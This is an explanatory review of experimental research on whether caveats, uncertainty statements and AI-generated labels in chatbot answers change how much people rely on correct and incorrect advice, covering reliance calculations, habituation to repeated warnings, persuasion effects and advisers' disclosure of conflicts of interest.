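The main objection to this case is that a caveat may make people discount right and wrong answers equally, which does harm when the adviser is usually right.

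Suppose a person asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions, accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, and gives the opposite answer to the rest. One caveat lowers acceptance to 70% for both. Another helps the person tell right answers from wrong ones, and lowers acceptance to 85% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones. The table shows how many questions the person answers correctly, rounded to whole numbers.

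| Chatbot's accuracy | No caveat | Equal discounting | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 63 |
| 80% | 74 | 62 | 76 |
| 95% | 86 | 68 | 83 |

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, a caveat that makes the person discount right and wrong answers equally leads them to reject four more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones, so they make 12 fewer correct decisions in total. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, even the caveat that helps the person tell right answers from wrong ones lowers the total, because there are so few wrong answers to reject.

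The general condition is simple. Let p be the chatbot's accuracy, and suppose the caveat lowers acceptance of right answers by R percentage points and of wrong answers by W. The person gets more questions right only if:

(1 − p) × W > p × R

If AI advice is 80% accurate, a caveat has to reduce the acceptance rate for wrong answers more than four times as much as the rate for right ones to make people reject more wrong answers than right ones. At 95% accuracy, the reduction has to be more than 19 times as large.

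Someone who favours caveats can reply that some mistakes do more harm than others. If acting on a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as ignoring a right one, a caveat is worthwhile at 95% accuracy even if it makes people discount right and wrong answers equally. That could be true of advice about a drug dose, but it is hard to believe of advice about a warm towel. Bo and colleagues similarly advise designers to decide which error matters more in each setting, and they give medicine and law as fields where following a bad answer can be especially harmful.

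The experiment by Kim and colleagues is good evidence against pure equal discounting, at least for first-person caveats. The AI was right on exactly half of the questions, and at 50% accuracy equal discounting leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, as in the first row of the table. The rise in accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8% therefore means that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An exploratory analysis by the researchers supports this:

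| Answers people agreed with | No caveat | First-person caveat | Impersonal caveat | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |

Among people who saw first-person caveats, agreement with the AI's wrong answers fell by almost 15 points, while agreement with its right answers did not fall. But they still ended up with the AI's wrong answer more than half the time, far more often than people who never saw the AI's answer.

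Comparing answers with and without the phrase inside each group gives a less encouraging result. In the impersonal group, the phrase lowered agreement with right answers from 94.8% to 83.1% and with wrong ones from 67.2% to 52.0%. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the condition above implies that the phrase would leave them with fewer correct answers once the AI's accuracy passed about 57%. In the first-person group, the threshold would be around 70%. Both thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain by several points. Part of the difference in agreement may also come from people placing extra trust in answers without the phrase, rather than doubting answers with it.

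The caveats helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the researchers had attached them at random and they therefore carried no information about which answers were wrong. The most likely explanation is that they prompted some people to check. In the first-person group, 34.1% reported searching the internet themselves when the answer had a caveat, compared with 23.0% when it did not. Thirteen of the 186 participants who saw caveats wrote that the system's uncertainty had led them to search for themselves. However, the three groups that saw AI answers did not differ significantly in how much they searched overall, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

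The classroom study can't show whether students got better at recognising mistakes or just trusted the tutor less. Most of the tutor's advice on the question was poor, so trusting all of it less would have been enough for students to keep more marks.

Bo and colleagues, whose experiment with law school questions and jars of beans included both good and bad advice, were able to test for discrimination directly. They compared three modifications of the advice from GPT-4o. One was the reminder to verify. Another highlighted in red or pink the words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and told participants that these were uncertain. The third was not a caveat. It gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so that participants had to work it out. The results for the law school questions, among people whose first answer differed from the chatbot's, were as follows:

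| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes made people less likely to switch to wrong advice, but only the reminder did so without also making them less likely to switch to right advice. The highlighting came closest to reducing both rates equally, with a fall of 18 points for wrong advice and 14 for right advice, although the fall for right advice was not statistically significant. The researchers measured discrimination by dividing the rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement among the three.

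Surprisingly, a fixed sentence did better than highlighting that varied with the text. One likely reason is that a word in a correct answer can have a low probability because there were several good ways to phrase the same point. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice, so the colours may have put them off the whole answer.

With the jars, the reminder's effect looked much more like a general drop in reliance on advice, both good and bad. The reminder significantly lowered the average weight people gave to advice. When the researchers counted only moves of more than half the distance to the chatbot's number as reliance, reliance on good advice fell from 80% to 74% and reliance on bad advice from 61% to 53%. The ratio of the first to the second barely changed, from 1.32 to 1.38.

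The difference between the tasks fits the idea that a caveat helps by prompting people to check the advice. A participant who takes the reminder seriously can reread a logic question and look for the flaw in the chatbot's argument. But nobody can count the beans hidden in the middle of a photographed jar, so a participant who doubts the advice can only shift their estimate less toward it. Bo and colleagues point to another difference, that the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, which may have led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to disregard it.

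The favourable result for the reminder is also fragile. Each participant answered only two law school questions. The researchers ran 36 significance tests on measures of reliance, counting both tasks and three definitions of reliance for the jars, so a single p-value of 0.04 is not strong evidence. People who saw the reminder did not give significantly more accurate final answers in either task than people who saw plain advice.

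## The case that caveats change almost nothing

Sceptics give two reasons for thinking that caveats change almost nothing, and these lead to different predictions. If people judge an answer by its content and by how well it reads, a caveat should have almost no effect even the first time they see one. If people ignore caveats because they have seen so many, caveats should work at first and then lose their effect.

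Non-experts can find it hard to tell a good answer from one that merely reads well. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 300 people evaluated answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers, and a language model generated the rest, which physicians had graded as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart, and on average they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The experiment was not about caveats, though, and people who can't judge an answer's content arguably have more reason to pay attention to a caveat.

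### A warning for medical students

Kıyak and colleagues tested a general error warning with 186 fourth-year medical students. They wrote three clinical cases, each with signs of two possible diagnoses. Students chose a diagnosis, then read feedback under ChatGPT's name that always contradicted their choice and explained why the other diagnosis was correct. They could then switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

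Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. Changes were rare, and the estimate of the warning's effect is imprecise. If every student completed all three cases, there were 558 decisions and fewer than 90 changes. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a change with the warning by the odds without it, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. With a baseline of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to a rate of change with the warning of roughly 8% to 32%, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible.

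The average weight of advice was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier analysis that pooled many advice experiments, though the comparison is rough because these students had only two options. Kıyak and colleagues argue that the students found ChatGPT so unconvincing to begin with that a warning could hardly lower its influence further, which they call a behavioural floor. If they are right, the students didn't need the warning, which is different from ignoring it. The same notice might still work on people who trust chatbots more.

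Many people do trust them more, including the participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues who adopted wrong answers to law school questions. Medical training doesn't guarantee scepticism either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free suggestions.

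The students may not have been at a floor. A rate of 15% can still fall, and it may also have been low because each student had just committed to a diagnosis that fitted the case as well as the alternative did. Since both diagnoses fitted, following ChatGPT was not a mistake, so the trial can't show whether the warning protects people from bad advice. There was one hint that the warning affected how students thought. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

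### A disclaimer after a misleading article

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, used the same ChatGPT notice with people whose views were easier to influence. Their two experiments, with 1,223 Americans in total, concerned trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers chose this topic because most people have heard of it but have no firm opinion.

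In the first experiment, most of the 603 participants read a misleading, one-sided case for trickle-down economics that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT, while a control group read about a retiring radio host. Some readers of the economics article saw a human author's name on it, and others saw ChatGPT's. One group that saw ChatGPT's name also read the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes after finishing the article. Another read a 174-word warning before the article that AI systems absorb human biases and can produce false claims. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and their general trust in AI-generated information.

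The article moved people's opinions towards the theory about equally whether it carried the human name or ChatGPT's. The disclaimer had no significant effect on the article's influence. The source warning lowered trust in AI-generated information, but the article still influenced people who had read the warning to about the same degree.

Spearing and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. For the disclaimer's effect on the article's influence, the data were 5.78 times as likely under no effect as under a range of possible effects, which is moderate evidence against a large effect but doesn't exclude a small one. With about 100 people in each group, the reported test results imply that the article itself shifted opinion by a d of about 0.64 and that the disclaimer reduced this by about 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 0.34 decrease to a 0.21 increase. If the true reduction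 were 0.34, the disclaimer would have removed about half of the article's influence.

The second experiment, with 620 people, tested a correction instead of the disclaimer. The new article contained seven misleading arguments, some of them with invented experts and statistics. Some readers then saw a 77-word note with a summary of common criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. Others read a longer source warning before the article, and one group read both.

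| | General trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (first experiment) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Source warning (first experiment) | Lower | No significant change |
| Source warning (second experiment) | Lower | No significant change (d = 0.25) |
| Correction (second experiment) | No significant change | Lower (d = 0.36) |
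| Source warning and correction (second experiment) | Lower | Lower, with no significant difference from the control group |

By the usual threshold for statistical significance, the correction worked but the source warning alone did not. The difference between them was small and not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that a correction works better than a source warning. Only using both brought people's opinions back to about the control group's level.

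One explanation from Spearing and colleagues is that readers of the source warning became more suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. This fits the results of Bo and colleagues, whose reminder to verify seemed more useful where people could check the reasoning. The explanation also points to a difficulty for chatbots. A fact-checker can follow a misleading article with a correction, but a chatbot able to identify an error in its own answer could leave the error out.

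The participants read a finished article on an economic policy and did not talk to the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do about a stiff neck has a personal stake in the answer and may read a caveat more carefully. The effect may also depend on readers' politics. Spearing and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a disclaimer made Democrats doubt a story that suited their politics but not one that didn't, and the reverse was true of Republicans.

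### Missed, or too vague to matter

In an experiment by Greussing and colleagues, a disclaimer about a chatbot's training data had little effect on how people rated its health information. In October 2023, 508 people in Germany imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, and read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, answered a user's questions about it. In half the conditions, people learned beforehand that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

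The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It slightly lowered their ratings of its objectivity, but by less than the fairly high threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect, equivalent to a d of 0.30. The estimated drops in trustworthiness and credibility were equivalent to about 0.14 and 0.12, close to the 0.14 fall in belief that Wittenberg and colleagues found when they labeled AI-generated images. That fall counted as a real effect in their much larger sample. The German results are therefore about as consistent with a small effect as with no effect.

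People's existing attitudes mattered far more. Those who already liked chatbots rated ChatAI much more favourably, as did those who had no objection to nanoparticles in sunscreen. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the information may have agreed with what people already believed, giving them no reason to think about its source.

Inattention is another possible reason, since 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered being told about the chatbot's data sources. But the disclaimer had no significant effect among those who passed either, so forgetting or missing it can't be the whole explanation, although excluding more than half the sample makes a small effect harder to detect. The researchers also suggest that the disclaimer was too general, and that a warning about a particular claim might work better.

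Readers evidently consider the source as well as the content when the source is given as a name and a role. In a second experiment with 1,059 people, Greussing and colleagues presented equivalent information as coming from either ChatAI or a human scientist. People rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But both experiments used accurate text and measured only opinions, so neither could show whether a disclaimer stops people from acting on a false answer.

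### What repetition does to a warning

Participants in these experiments saw a caveat a few times at most, whereas a regular chatbot user may see the same notice every day. Much of the evidence on repeated warnings comes from computer security, where people often see warnings about viruses, unsafe websites and apps that request access to private data.

Habituation is the weakening of a response through repetition. According to a common theory, the brain forms a model of what it has seen and compares what it sees next with that model. When the two match, the brain responds less, and the person pays less attention without deciding to. Changing how a warning looks, or not showing it for a while, can restore the response.

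Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. They measured responses with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in areas that process images fell steadily over the six viewings. Some other areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but there too the response to both faded at a similar rate. People seem to lose attention to repeated warnings much as they do to ordinary screens.

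Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people for longer, scanning them and tracking their eye movements on five consecutive days. During a three-second view, people's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. It declined more slowly when the researchers varied a warning's appearance, for example by adding a symbol, turning the background red or making the message shake.

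Less attention doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank apps from an online store. Before each download, they saw a list of the permissions the app would get. The researchers had told them to reject any app whose list included one of four risky permissions, such as selling their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these. In reality, the researchers controlled the store and the apps were safe.

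At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with a risky permission. By the end, those who always saw the warning in the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw a design that kept changing rejected 76%.

Habituation may not account for the whole decline. The students had installed risky-looking apps without visible harm, and they may have reasonably concluded that the danger was small. But both groups had that experience, so the 21-percentage-point difference made by the changing design is more likely due to lost attention.

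### From security warnings to chatbot replies

The AI disclaimer most like these security warnings is the general error warning at the edge of the chat window, which has the same words in the same place every time. People may habituate to it even faster because, unlike a security warning, it doesn't interrupt them or make them decide whether to continue.

A competence disclaimer inside a reply is harder to compare with these warnings, because it is part of the text the person wants to read and a chatbot can word it differently each time. But these differences may not do much to hold people's attention. In the field experiment, caution fell by 32 points among students who always saw the same warning design, even though the permissions listed in it changed from app to app. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment in which only 14% of people immediately noticed a change in the content of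 a message they had seen many times in quick succession. Someone used to skipping "I'm not a doctor" at the top of a reply might also skip "I'm not sure about this dose" in the same position.

How often caveats appear should matter too. People are probably much more likely to tune out disclaimers if a chatbot adds them to nine replies in ten than if it adds them to one in a hundred. Someone who asks about their health twice a year also has months to forget the last disclaimer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, uncertainty statements reduced reliance, but they were new to the participants and appeared on only half the answers, so their effect might shrink with daily use.

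None of the chatbot experiments described so far varied how often people saw a caveat. Todkar attributes the weak effect of disclaimers to habituation, but each participant read only about ten texts, and the survey did not measure how responses changed with repetition. A banner above texts about AI received an average influence rating of 3.11, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer. This difference is cited as evidence that people overlook banners, but it is far too small to mean anything.

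Earlier exposure could also have affected the results of Kıyak and colleagues and of Spearing and colleagues, because both used ChatGPT's real notice, which many participants had probably seen before. The notice may have had little effect because participants had learned to ignore it, or because they already knew that chatbots make mistakes. Researchers could separate these explanations by hiding the notice from a random group of users for several weeks, then comparing how they respond to it with how users who kept seeing it respond.

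*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied conditions closer to everyday use. Forty-five people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day installed a browser extension, and a second AI model reviewed each reply for problems such as overconfidence or possible invention of facts. In the first week the extension recorded its findings without showing them, and in the second week it displayed a small coloured label under the reply. It flagged about 44% of replies that week. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used the chatbots.

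These labels referred to particular replies, which should make them harder to dismiss than a fixed notice. But one week is a short time to observe habituation, and participants could earn up to $40 extra for giving feedback on at least 25 labels. That gave them a reason to keep reading labels they might otherwise have ignored.

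## The case that caveats make the answer more convincing

A caveat could also have the opposite of its intended effect and make the advice more convincing. Someone who reads "I'm not a doctor" may conclude that the chatbot is honest about its limits, and so trust its advice about the warm towel more than they would have without the caveat.

The idea comes from research on persuasion, mostly with advertisements and human speakers. Few of the studies involve AI, and those few support the idea only weakly.

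### How an admission could add credibility

The usual explanation is attribution, which is how people work out why someone said something. If a car dealer only praises a car, the car may be good, or the dealer may just want to sell it. If the dealer also mentions that the boot is small, the wish to sell no longer explains everything the dealer says. The buyer then has some reason to think the dealer is honest and to believe the praise. An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest might seem more honest for the same reason.

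But an admission also contains bad news, and the net effect depends on which matters more. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all advisers are candid and half are bluffers. The reader expects candid advisers to be right 80% of the time and bluffers 50% of the time, so an unknown adviser has a 65% chance of being right. The reader also expects 60% of candid advisers to admit a limit, but only 10% of bluffers. Out of 100 advisers, 30 candid ones and 5 bluffers would do so. The chance that an adviser who admits a limit is right is therefore:

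(30 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.5) / 35 = 0.76

In this example, apparent honesty alone raises the reader's confidence in the advice by 11 percentage points. If the reader also decides that the limit lowers any adviser's accuracy by 20 points, that confidence drops to 56%, below the original 65%. The caveat therefore makes the advice more convincing only if the limit lowers accuracy by less than about 11 points.

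The same disclaimer could therefore help one answer and hurt another. Most people probably think it takes no medical training to recommend a warm towel, so "I'm not a doctor" weakens that advice very little. It should weaken advice about a drug dose much more.

The adviser also gets credit for honesty only if the reader thinks a bluffer would have left the caveat out. If a company puts the same caveat in every reply for legal reasons, honest and bluffing advisers are equally likely to include it, so readers can't use it to tell them apart. A few participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues suspected that the AI's caveats were there to avoid liability.

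### Messages that admit a weakness

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it includes points against its own conclusion. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a PsyBlog article, summarises Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20,111 participants. On average, two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones.

This advantage depends on answering the opposing point, not just conceding it. A car dealer might say that the boot is small but the back seats fold flat. Most chatbot caveats include only the concession. In the stiff-neck reply, the chatbot says it is not a doctor but gives no reason to trust its advice anyway. A more persuasive version might add that physiotherapists commonly suggest the same exercises.

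A message can also make its source seem more credible without being more persuasive. *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* describes advertising research in which people find the source of a two-sided message more credible but tend to have less favourable attitudes towards the message. If the same is true of chatbots, caveats could lead people to rate a chatbot as more honest on a questionnaire even while they follow its advice less.

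The type of weakness matters as well. *When Small Means Comfortable* (2003) tested advertisements in which the weakness implied a strength, such as a small place that might therefore have a cosy atmosphere. Mentioning a weakness made the source more credible, and linking it logically to a strength made people think better of that strength, especially when they had time to think about the message. "I'm not a doctor" doesn't imply a strength, but a chatbot could create such a link by saying that it can't examine the person's neck and will therefore suggest only things that are safe for almost anyone.

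Any benefit is likely to be small and hard to predict. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story and whether to threaten the audience with bad consequences. For a typical choice, the average difference between the better and worse option was a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2. If individual weights of advice have a standard deviation of 0.4, an effect of that size would raise the average weight from 0.50 to 0.58.

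O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals, which show where the effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall. These intervals typically included both positive and negative values, even when the researchers accounted for the conditions that were supposed to make a choice work. The option that is better on average can therefore easily be worse in a particular case. A designer who knew that admissions help on average still could not be confident that a given disclaimer would make a given answer more convincing.

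### Experts who sound unsure

In three experiments, Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) found that experts were more persuasive when they sounded unsure, while non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain. Their explanation was that people take more interest in a message when the speaker's confidence doesn't match the speaker's expertise.

If people regard a chatbot as an expert, this theory predicts that "I'm not sure, but" makes its answer more persuasive. The theory might also predict that disclaiming expertise makes an answer more persuasive, because a chatbot that says it is not a doctor and then gives firm instructions about the towel sounds like a confident non-expert, which is the other mismatch. That is a considerable stretch, though, because the experiments varied how certain the speakers sounded, not whether they disclaimed expertise.

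The original finding has also failed a large replication. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. Their study was a Registered Report, which means that the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They found the following:

| Person recommending the restaurant | Advantage of sounding certain (d) | 95% confidence interval |
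|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.52 |
| Non-expert | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.36 |

Experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, the opposite of what Karmarkar and Tormala had found. The results fit a simpler theory, the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a speaker who sounds sure knows more. Løhre and colleagues also tested whether the reason a speaker gave for being certain or uncertain changed the effect, but it did not change it in the way they had predicted. On this evidence, an uncertainty statement should make an answer slightly less convincing, whether or not people consider the chatbot an expert.

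### Uncertain advisers and uncertain advice

Uncertainty might do less harm if the adviser is specific about it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separates an adviser's lack of confidence from uncertainty in the advice itself. In 11 studies, 4,806 people forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. They rated the advice in some studies and chose between two advisers in others.

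Many of the forecasts were about sport. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes some advisers who said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game and others who began with "I am not sure, but I think". The researchers separately varied the forecast itself, which could be a definite result, a 57% chance of a win, a statement that one team was more likely to win, or a range of total points. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

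People rated advisers who said they were unsure less favourably than confident ones. But they rated uncertain forecasts at least as highly as definite ones, and when they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to pick the one whose forecast was uncertain. However, they disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added the word "probably".

These results count against the idea that any admission of uncertainty makes advice more convincing, and chatbots express uncertainty in almost exactly the words "I am not sure, but." Kim and colleagues similarly found that a first-person phrase of this kind lowered people's confidence in AI answers. To get the benefit found in the 2018 studies, a chatbot would do better to say that about seven in ten stiff necks like this improve within a week, provided it had a basis for the figure.

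The same researchers later measured whether people follow advice, which ratings don't capture. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 preregistered experiments with 17,615 people. In ten of them the advice came from a statistical model, and those ten are the closest evidence that stating uncertainty can make people rely more on a machine.

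In a typical experiment, participants predicted how many points two American football teams would score in total. They then saw the model's best guess, for example 45 points. Some also saw its statement that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. For each game they chose whether to submit their own number or the model's, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. The share of choices that went to the adviser's number was as follows in four of the experiments:

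| Task | Participants | Adviser | Best guess only | With interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball scores | 377 | Model | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Baseball hits | 1,076 | Model | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Football scores | 3,842 | Model | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Answers to a survey | 1,959 | Person | 34.8% | 40.6% or 40.8% |

The two figures for the survey task are for 75% and 95% intervals, so the confidence level made almost no difference. In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the sports experiments, the increase was about 3 percentage points. An experiment on Covid-19 deaths measured the weight of advice, which rose from 0.48 to 0.52.

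Intervals may be convincing for reasons other than perceived honesty. Gaertig and Simmons point out that an interval also lets people check their own guess. Someone who predicted 75 points and learns that the model's range is 30 to 60 has a good reason to switch to the model's number. "I may be wrong" gives them nothing to check their guess against. A precise range may also make the model look more competent, because it suggests that the calculations were done properly.

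Adding an interval to a forecast increased the influence of bad advice as well as good. In one baseball experiment with 1,205 people, the researchers distorted the model's forecasts for some participants by adding or subtracting several hits. People followed the distorted forecasts less than the undistorted ones, but the interval's effect did not differ significantly between the two. In another experiment, a human adviser's forecasts were random and worse on average than the participants' own, yet adding an interval raised the share of choices that went to the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%. An interval can therefore increase overreliance, even though it is more informative than most caveats.

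Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that people became less confident in a number when a scientific source put a range around it, but Gaertig and Simmons note in their review of earlier work that there was no evidence that people trusted the source less. This weakens the claim that admitting uncertainty ruins a source's reputation. It doesn't show that the admission makes the information more convincing, and a caveat should make people less confident in an uncertain number.

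None of the chatbot experiments described so far found clear evidence that a caveat made people rely more on the answer overall. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who saw the reminder to verify switched to correct law school answers slightly more often but to wrong ones much less often, so the reminder probably did not make the advice more credible in general.

Researchers could test the honesty view directly by showing people the same chatbot advice with and without a competence disclaimer, asking how honest the chatbot seemed, and measuring the weight of advice. If the view is right, the disclaimer should increase both perceived honesty and the weight of advice, and the weight should increase most among people who thought the disclaimer was sincere.

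### A claimed transparency paradox

Todkar claims that some people trusted AI text more because of its disclaimer, which they took as a sign of honesty or self-awareness, and calls this a transparency paradox. The survey doesn't establish this effect. Average trust across its 378 ratings was 3.94 out of 5, but Todkar never compares trust in texts with and without a disclaimer, so trust could have been just as high, or higher, without disclaimers.

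The study mainly compared placements of the disclaimer, and placement had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. The claim of raised trust comes from open-ended questions at the end of the survey. Todkar describes only one answer, from a person who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in the information. That answer shows the reaction can occur, but not how common it is or whether it outweighs the caution other people feel. The 52 participants were mostly highly educated, many with a master's degree, so their reactions may not be typical.

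The survey is also a poor match for a chatbot giving advice. The disclaimer on the AI texts described them as "general information about AI systems", so participants were rating short passages about AI, not an AI's answers to their own questions. A reader could take the disclaimer as a sensible remark about a fast-changing subject. The disclaimers on the finance and medical texts, which said they were not financial or medical advice, are closer to those in chatbot replies, but the paradox applies only to the AI texts.

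### An AI label that helped false posts

*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) found a much clearer increase in credibility, though from a label identifying content as AI-generated. Between March and May 2024, the researchers showed 433 people in China eight health posts in the style of Weibo, a social media platform similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all eight posts, which covered food safety and disease prevention. Four were accurate and four were false. Each post was randomly shown with or without a red notice at the top that read, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

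The label lowered the credibility ratings of true posts by 0.21 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.30) and raised those of false posts by about 0.71 points. Without labels, people rated true posts about 0.84 points above false ones. With labels, they could no longer tell true posts from false ones, and rated the false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that was not significant.

Lin and Zhang had predicted the reverse. They expected the label to make people read more carefully, which should have made only the false posts less credible. They explain the result partly by the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are objective and accurate. If a false post presents its claim as a plain fact, the label may make the claim seem like the output of a neutral instrument. True posts may lose credibility because readers no longer feel that a human expert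 wrote the explanation and is accountable for it.

They did not measure whether readers had these thoughts, but one result partly supports the explanation. For false posts about food, the label raised credibility by 1.42 points among people with relatively few negative attitudes towards AI and by 0.69 points among people with many. For false posts about disease, these attitudes made no significant difference.

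The label might instead have made people less sure of their own judgement, so they gave less extreme ratings. That would also lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false ones. Each person saw posts with and without labels, so the labels may also have affected how people judged the unlabelled posts. The large average effect may be partly due to the particular false posts used, since there were only two on each topic.

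The finding also conflicts with experiments in the United States by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which labels that identified images as AI-generated lowered belief in misleading posts. Lin and Zhang suggest that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China, which could make the machine heuristic stronger there. But the American experiments used images, so the type of content could also explain the difference.

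Even if the effect is real, it differs from the honesty effect. The label identifies the author as a machine without warning that the text may be wrong, and the word "detected" suggests that someone else discovered this, so the AI gets no credit for candour. Participants also judged posts they had not asked for and made no decision based on them. The data are from 2024, and many people will have seen far more AI mistakes since then, which could weaken any assumption that machines are objective.

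## The case that disclosure makes advisers bolder

Most of the experiments described so far changed only the caveat, not the advice, so they could measure only the caveat's effect on readers. But an adviser who has to give a caveat may also change their advice. If the advice gets worse by more than readers discount it, readers end up worse off than if they had seen no caveat.

The evidence comes from research on conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains if the listener makes a particular choice. For example, a financial adviser might disclose that they earn a commission on the fund they recommend. The advisers in these studies were people, not AI systems, and they disclosed a motive rather than a missing qualification, such as not being a doctor.

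### Coins in a jar

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full figures. The researchers assigned 147 students to be either advisers or estimators and had them value six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average.

In each round, an adviser examined a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote an estimate. Estimators earned up to $5 for accuracy and nothing if their estimate was off by more than $5.

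Some advisers earned money on the same terms, and a note under their suggestion said so. The others earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50. For half of these advisers, a note in large bold type disclosed this to the estimator.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
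|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Among advisers paid for high estimates, disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00. Estimates were $3.35 below the advice without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure, so estimators took off an extra $2.67. The rest of the increase went into their estimates:

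$4.00 − $2.67 = $1.33

With disclosure, estimators earned about a fifth less and advisers about a quarter more. The increases in the advice and in estimators' errors were statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers).

With disclosure, the estimators' average estimate was $18.14, almost exactly right, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice partly corrected for this. Their losses came from individual estimates, which were further from the truth, probably because advisers differed more in how much they exaggerated and estimators could not tell how much to take off.

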